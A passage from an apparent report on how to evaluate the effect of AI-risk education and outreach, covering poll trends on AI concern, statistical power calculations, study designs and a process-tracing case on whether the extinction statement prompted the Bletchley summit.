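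Two successes are too few to show which of these conditions matter. DARE also had a very wide reach, a concrete aim and the support of parents, schools and the government, yet it had no lasting effect. One difference is that its 17 lessons took at most 17 hours, and pupils then spent years among friends who might drink or smoke. That fits the idea that long exposure is necessary, but Chen, Ren and Yang found no significant link between the length of climate teaching and its effect.

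### How far AI is similar

AI changes much faster than the subjects these programmes covered. China took six years to introduce its curriculum, partly because provinces waited until they had trained their teachers. A textbook on AI written in 2024 would have been badly out of date by 2026. Lessons could focus on what changes more slowly, such as how to check a claim or why experts disagree about the risks. But rapid change would still complicate a staggered evaluation, because places that joined later would receive different lessons as the technology changed. The average effect across all places might not match the effect of any one version of the lessons.

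People also disagree about which beliefs a programme on AI should encourage. The Chinese government decided what students should think, and the exam rewarded them for learning it. A fair lesson on AI risk would present both sides. Some pupils might become more worried and others less, leaving the average unchanged even if everyone understood the issue better. Researchers who measured only the average change in concern, as Cantoni and colleagues did with trust in officials, would then wrongly conclude that the lesson had no effect.

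Programmes on AI also face far more rival messages. Brazilian viewers saw small families in novela after novela, whereas someone interested in AI can, in one evening, watch a film about extinction, an industry-funded film about a bright future and a chatbot making a silly mistake. Competing information may matter less than this suggests, though. The new Chinese textbooks did not have a significantly different effect on students who followed foreign media, even though those students already held different political views.

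Programmes on AI also differ in how concrete their aims are. Checking a chatbot's answer before using it is a specific habit that a lesson can teach and a researcher can observe. Worry about losing control of AI is more like trust in Chinese officials, an attitude that involves few everyday actions. The textbooks changed trust in officials without clearly changing political behaviour, and lessons on existential risk might similarly change attitudes without clearly changing behaviour.

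The design of these studies may be the most useful thing to borrow from them. A film on a streaming service or a free online course is available everywhere at once. This also made *16 and Pregnant* hard to evaluate, because, as Jaeger and colleagues note, such changes have no clear counterfactual. School lessons usually start in some districts before others, since a sponsor rarely has enough trainers to reach every district in the same year. The sponsor could draw lots to decide which districts go first, which would remove the doubts about the order of rollout that affect the Chinese and Brazilian studies.

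If AI lessons had an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, at the lower end of the Chinese results, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need more if whole districts started the lessons together. Pupils who leave school before the lessons reach their district never receive them, so researchers could still compare neighbouring year groups ten years later, provided that someone has kept a record of who was taught what.

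## Opinion polls over time and the problem of assigning credit

When a film or course reaches a whole country at once, sponsors tend to look for its effect in national opinion polls. Polls can show change only if they repeat a question in the same words, and Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare.

### What the repeated polls show

The best American series comes from Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the percentage who felt more concerned than excited, as reported in Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

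| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The question's wording has been identical since December 2022, according to the full results from Pew Research Center (2026). The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks.

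Almost all of the rise came in the eight months after December 2022. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *The AI Doc* both came out between the last two surveys. The national figure rose by 2 points between those surveys, which is within the margin of error for comparing two polls of this size.

Average concern has been flat since 2023, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. The rise fits the idea that young adults' views are easier to change, but the fall among older people was almost as large. Not every young adult behind the rise changed their mind, because five of the twelve year groups in the youngest category in 2026 were under 18 in 2021, and these new adults replaced some of the people Pew had questioned then.

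Gallup asked a different question and found a different trend. Its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Sponsors who wanted to reassure people and sponsors who wanted to warn them could both claim success by choosing which years to compare. Gallup agrees with Pew about adults under 30, among whom the share giving this answer rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

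Chapman University's October 2026 survey of American fears attracted more attention but is weaker evidence of change. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that two fears about AI entered the survey's top ten for the first time: that it will harm the political process (third) and that it will harm the economy (seventh). However, Ayhan's *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!* (2026) explains that the researchers first asked separate questions about fears of AI in 2026. These fears could not have made the list earlier, however common they were.

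The ranking also exaggerates small differences. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that fear of AI had overtaken fear of a loved one falling seriously ill. The figures in Ayhan's article are 51.9% for AI harming politics and 51.8% for a loved one's illness. Fear of AI harming the economy, at 49.7%, ranked below fear of a loved one's illness and fear of a loved one's death.

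In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024), 46.8% of respondents were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work. In its *Chapman Survey of American Fears* (2025), the figure was 49.2%. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could easily produce that difference.

YouGov has asked people in Britain since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, and no other cause on the list rose in the final 15 months (YouGov, 2023). British opinion jumped at about the same time as American concern, which suggests a shared cause.

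But YouGov published the 17% figure just after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had made headlines, so YouGov may have measured a temporary peak. YouGov's September 2026 article *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of warnings. If pollsters ask about AI mostly when it is in the news, their results will make the public look more worried than it usually is.

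### Concern, belief in extinction and salience

People can become more concerned about AI in daily life without becoming more worried about extinction. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines the "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned" responses.

| Survey | Concerned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
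| November 2023 | 43% | YouGov (2023) |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | MarketingProfs, reporting YouGov |
| March 2025 | 37% | YouGov (2025) |
| June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |

This concern fell by ten points while Pew's measure of general concern stayed almost level. This concern then rose by six points in three months of 2025, returning to its November 2023 level. An organisation that began work in March 2025 could therefore report an increase, while one that had been campaigning since 2023 could not. The June 2025 survey had 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, so even the recovery is uncertain.

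By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity depended more on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern had risen among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A possible threat to survival is a weaker idea than the end of the human race, so the gap between 43% and 73% does not measure how much opinion changed.

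Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat it as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two, only about 2% did both. About two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two therefore did not expect it to cause extinction, and presumably chose it for other reasons.

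Each month Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Between January and July 2026, the share naming computers or technology reached 1% only in April. Gallup has no separate category for AI, and it might count an answer about losing work to AI under unemployment. In slides from Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in January 2026 but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. Salience is therefore low but seems to be growing. A programme could increase it without changing any of the percentages in Pew's series.

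### Other explanations for the rise

At least seven other things could have made people more worried about AI: using chatbots, fear for jobs, data centres, incidents involving AI systems, news coverage, company advertising and party politics.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults used chatbots by February 2026, substantially more than in summer 2024. It is unclear whether wider use makes people more worried. Marketplace notes that heavy users of AI feared it less in Chapman's survey, though perhaps because people who like AI use it more. But young adults have become more wary of AI, even though many of them use it.

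Fear for jobs has probably pushed up concern about AI. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Pew found an increase from 64% to 71% between 2024 and 2026. But YouGov found that the share of workers expecting fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, so people may expect AI to take mostly other people's jobs.

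Data centres have turned AI into a local issue about land, water and electricity. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. People who object to a local data centre may start to dislike AI in general without having heard any argument about extinction.

The effects of incidents and news coverage are hard to separate, because most people learn of incidents from the news. Quinnipiac ran its September 2026 survey after warnings about rogue AI agents. Even then, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Advertising carries conflicting messages, since companies promote AI products while campaign groups and the industry's political funds argue about regulation.

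The growing gap between liberals and conservatives suggests that politics matters too. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. People may be following politicians they trust, or turning against a technology they associate with the other side, but a campaign that reached mostly liberals could produce the same gap. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, so the parties have not yet divided the public completely.

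The timeline shows how many of these influences coincided with the programmes.

| Period | Programmes and public warnings | Other influences | Polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to August 2023 | Open letter calling for a six-month pause (March), statement on extinction (May) | First months of ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, and heavy news coverage | Pew: concern up from 38% to 52%. Britain: AI as a likely cause of extinction up from 7% to 17% |
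| September 2023 to December 2024 | Experience AI lessons in schools | Chatbots spread | Pew: 51%. YouGov: concern about extinction down to 36% |
| 2025 | AI 2027 video (July), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September) | Rising fear for jobs, industry plans political advertising | Pew: 50% in June. YouGov: back to 43% in June |
| January to September 2026 | *The AI Doc* in cinemas (March) and on Netflix (September) | Opposition to data centres, incidents with rogue AI, midterm election campaign | Pew: 52% in June. Quinnipiac: 73% concerned about survival in September |

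Pew has asked its question in identical words five times, which gives four changes to explain. An analyst estimating the effects of one programme and seven rival causes would have eight unknowns and four equations. Even if each cause had the same effect every year, many different combinations of effects would fit the figures perfectly.

More frequent polls would help only with causes that have clear and separate dates. A sudden rise in the week of a film's release would be evidence of the film's effect if nothing else happened that week, but a course that runs for years has no single week in which to look for a rise.

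The causes also interact. Suppose people become worried only if they hear news of a rogue AI incident and then see a film about it. If this raises national concern by 3 points, the film-makers and the journalists could each truthfully say that none of the rise would have happened without them, so it makes no sense to divide the credit into shares that add up to 100%.

### Why small effects stay hidden

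Most programmes could at best hope to move national opinion slightly. To test whether a campaign raised support for a policy from 50% to 51%, researchers would need this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.51:

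n = 7.84 × (0.2500 + 0.2499) / 0.0001 ≈ 39,000.

That is about 11 times the 3,488 people in Pew's 2026 survey, and the study needs two such groups. Detecting a half-point difference takes four times as many people, or about 157,000 in each group, because the formula squares the difference.

The number grows again when researchers assign whole schools or towns instead of individuals. They multiply n by

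1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of people surveyed in each place and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in answers that lies between places. With 100 pupils per school and ρ = 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98. The study would then need about 117,000 pupils in each group, from 1,170 schools.

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes. If they also question the same people before the campaign, and the earlier answers correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for the earlier answers roughly halves the sample needed. Salience also takes fewer people to study than an opinion on which the country is evenly divided, because a change of the same size is easier to detect in a rarer outcome. Detecting a rise from 6% to 7% in the share of voters who put AI among their top two issues takes about 9,500 people in each group.

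Spillover, where people in the control group hear about the programme from others, makes effects even harder to detect. If a film raises its viewers' concern by 2 points and their conversations raise the control group's by 1, the measured effect is only 1 point. To estimate the spillover, researchers can randomly assign each town to have none, a quarter or three-quarters of its residents invited to see the film. If uninvited people's concern rises more in towns where more residents were invited, the idea is probably spreading by word of mouth.

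Competing campaigns can cancel each other out. If a warning campaign raises support for regulation by 3 points and an industry campaign lowers it by 3, a poll shows no change, although support would have shifted if either side had stopped. An experiment run while opponents stay quiet can overstate a campaign's effect, which may disappear once they respond.

Sponsors who publish only their successes also make campaigns look more effective than they are, as journals can with small classroom trials. When a test compares two groups of 1,000 people, only differences above about 4.4 percentage points are statistically significant. If a campaign really raises support by 1 point, every published success will therefore overstate the effect at least fourfold. A funder could prevent this by requiring sponsors to register each study in advance and publish the result.

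### Designs that could give an answer

Randomised invitations suit programmes that nobody can be made to attend, such as the library meetings of AI Civics. Suppose 30,000 library members agree to answer surveys, and organisers invite a random half to a discussion about AI. Of those invited, 12% attend, compared with 2% of the others, who hear about it elsewhere. Six months later, 30% of the invited half and 28.5% of the rest can explain why experts disagree about AI risk. Researchers divide the difference in understanding by the difference in attendance:

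(30 − 28.5) / (0.12 − 0.02) = 15 points.

The calculation estimates the effect on people who attended because they were invited. Comparing attenders with non-attenders would be misleading, because the attenders were probably better informed to begin with. The calculation assumes that the invitation affected people only through attendance, which would be wrong if it prompted people to read about AI at home. Detecting the 1.5-point difference reliably would also take nearly all of the 30,000.

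A staggered rollout would suit television advertisements about AI. A campaign group could randomly split 100 local television markets in half, start advertising in one half in January and the other in July, and compare how many messages members of Congress receive from each half between those dates. A campaign that begins in only five states, as the Future of Life Institute's did, gives a much weaker comparison, because one local scandal about AI could alter the result.

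Long-term panels can follow individuals while many things happen at once. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys with the same core questions about AI. The first, of 1,330 people, ended on 20 March 2026, a week before the film *The AI Doc* opened, and the second, of 1,320, began on 16 June. If the centre questioned the same people both times and asked whether they had seen the film, it could compare how viewers' and non-viewers' answers changed. But if 3% had seen it, the sample would include only about 40 viewers, and the margin of error on their answers could reach 15 points. Viewers would also have chosen to see the film, so a panel is most useful when researchers invite a random selection of its members to watch.

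All of these designs take years to show a lasting effect. Researchers can try to save time by using early outcomes to predict later ones. Suppose an AI course for 16-year-olds increases the share who choose a further course on AI policy by 4 percentage points. Records on an older generation show that people who took such a course were 10 percentage points more likely to work in AI policy by the age of 30. Multiplying the two predicts an increase of

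0.04 × 10 = 0.4 percentage points

in the share who will work in the field.

The prediction relies on the risky assumption that the programme affects the later outcome only through the early one, and that the link between the two is causal and will stay the same. Older students may have taken the policy course because they already wanted a policy career, while the new ones take it because a teacher suggested it. AI policy may also be a very different profession in 14 years. In the DARE trial in Kentucky, attitudes had improved a year after the lessons, which would have wrongly predicted less drug use later. A sponsor should treat the prediction as provisional and keep following the students.

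### Judging a single success

None of these designs works for an event that happens once, such as a parliament passing a law. Evaluators then have to examine the case itself. In contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, they write down each step by which the programme was expected to lead to the result, gather evidence for each step, consider other explanations, and look for more evidence where the account is weakest.

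Suppose a foundation pays a trade union to teach its members about AI, and two years later the state restricts automated dismissals. The evaluator would check whether the members learned anything, whether the union changed its policy as a result, whether it lobbied legislators, and whether those legislators used its arguments. If the union had adopted its policy before the training began, the case for crediting the programme fails at that step. If every step holds, the evaluator can reasonably say that the programme contributed to the restriction.

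Contribution analysis usually cannot show how much a programme contributed to a change. Every step the programme expected may have happened, up to the passing of a new law, even though the law would have passed without it, perhaps because of a newspaper investigation. A sponsor that writes the account itself will also tend to notice the evidence that supports it.

Process tracing gives more weight to evidence that can distinguish between rival explanations. Political scientists who use it distinguish two kinds of test. A "hoop test" checks for something that must be true if the explanation is right, so failing it rules the explanation out, but passing it proves little. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very surprising under any other explanation, so finding it strongly supports the explanation, but its absence proves little. If a film is said to have inspired a law, the claim would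 pass a hoop test if a minister had seen the film before drafting began, and a draft with a note crediting the film for a clause would be a smoking gun.

### Did a warning about extinction lead to the Bletchley summit?

People who believe that outreach on AI risk has changed policy often point to Britain, which held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The most specific version of the claim is that Rishi Sunak's government decided to hold it because of the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety had published that May.

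| Date in 2023 | Event | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | The government announces £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models | Weakens it, because official interest in AI safety came first |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The official account includes "existential threats" among the risks discussed | Weakens it, for the same reason |
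| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement | |
| Days later | Sunak says publicly that the government is looking very carefully at it | Supports it, because he knew of the statement before the summit's announcement |
| 7 June | The government announces the summit | Passes the hoop test on timing |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the statement in a speech about AI's risks | Supports an influence on how he argued his case |
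| 1–2 November | Governments at the summit sign a declaration that warns of catastrophic harm but does not mention extinction | Little bearing either way |

The claim passes two hoop tests: the statement came before the announcement, and Sunak knew about it. The greatest difficulty for the claim is the meeting on 24 May, where he was already discussing existential threats six days before the statement appeared. The three executives he met there later signed it, so he had already heard from some of its most prominent signatories in person. The eight days between the statement and the announcement were also a short time to plan an international summit from nothing, though long enough to decide to announce one.

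Other reasons for the summit are plausible. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI regulation, and said so that June. The open letter calling for a pause had appeared in March, and public concern was rising fast. Under some of these explanations, outreach still deserves credit, but the credit goes to different people.

Evaluators can show how each piece of evidence changes their view by using Bayes' rule:

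new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability if it is false).

Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that the summit would not have happened without the statement. The evaluator gives the discussion of existential threats on 24 May a 50% chance if that claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false. The odds fall to 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. The evaluator might then give Sunak's quick public response an 80% chance if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false, which raises the probability to about 43%. Another evaluator could reasonably judge these inputs differently, but writing them down lets critics see exactly where they disagree.

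The October speech is close to conclusive evidence that the statement gave Sunak an authoritative way to explain the danger. He quoted its words, which could hardly have come from anywhere else. But he gave the speech more than four months after announcing the summit, so it cannot show why he called the summit.

On this evidence, the statement probably influenced how the British government talked about AI risk, but it has not been shown to have caused the summit. Dated drafts of the summit plan would be the most useful further evidence. If officials proposed the summit before 30 May, the statement cannot have been the original reason for it, though it may still have helped to win the prime minister's approval.
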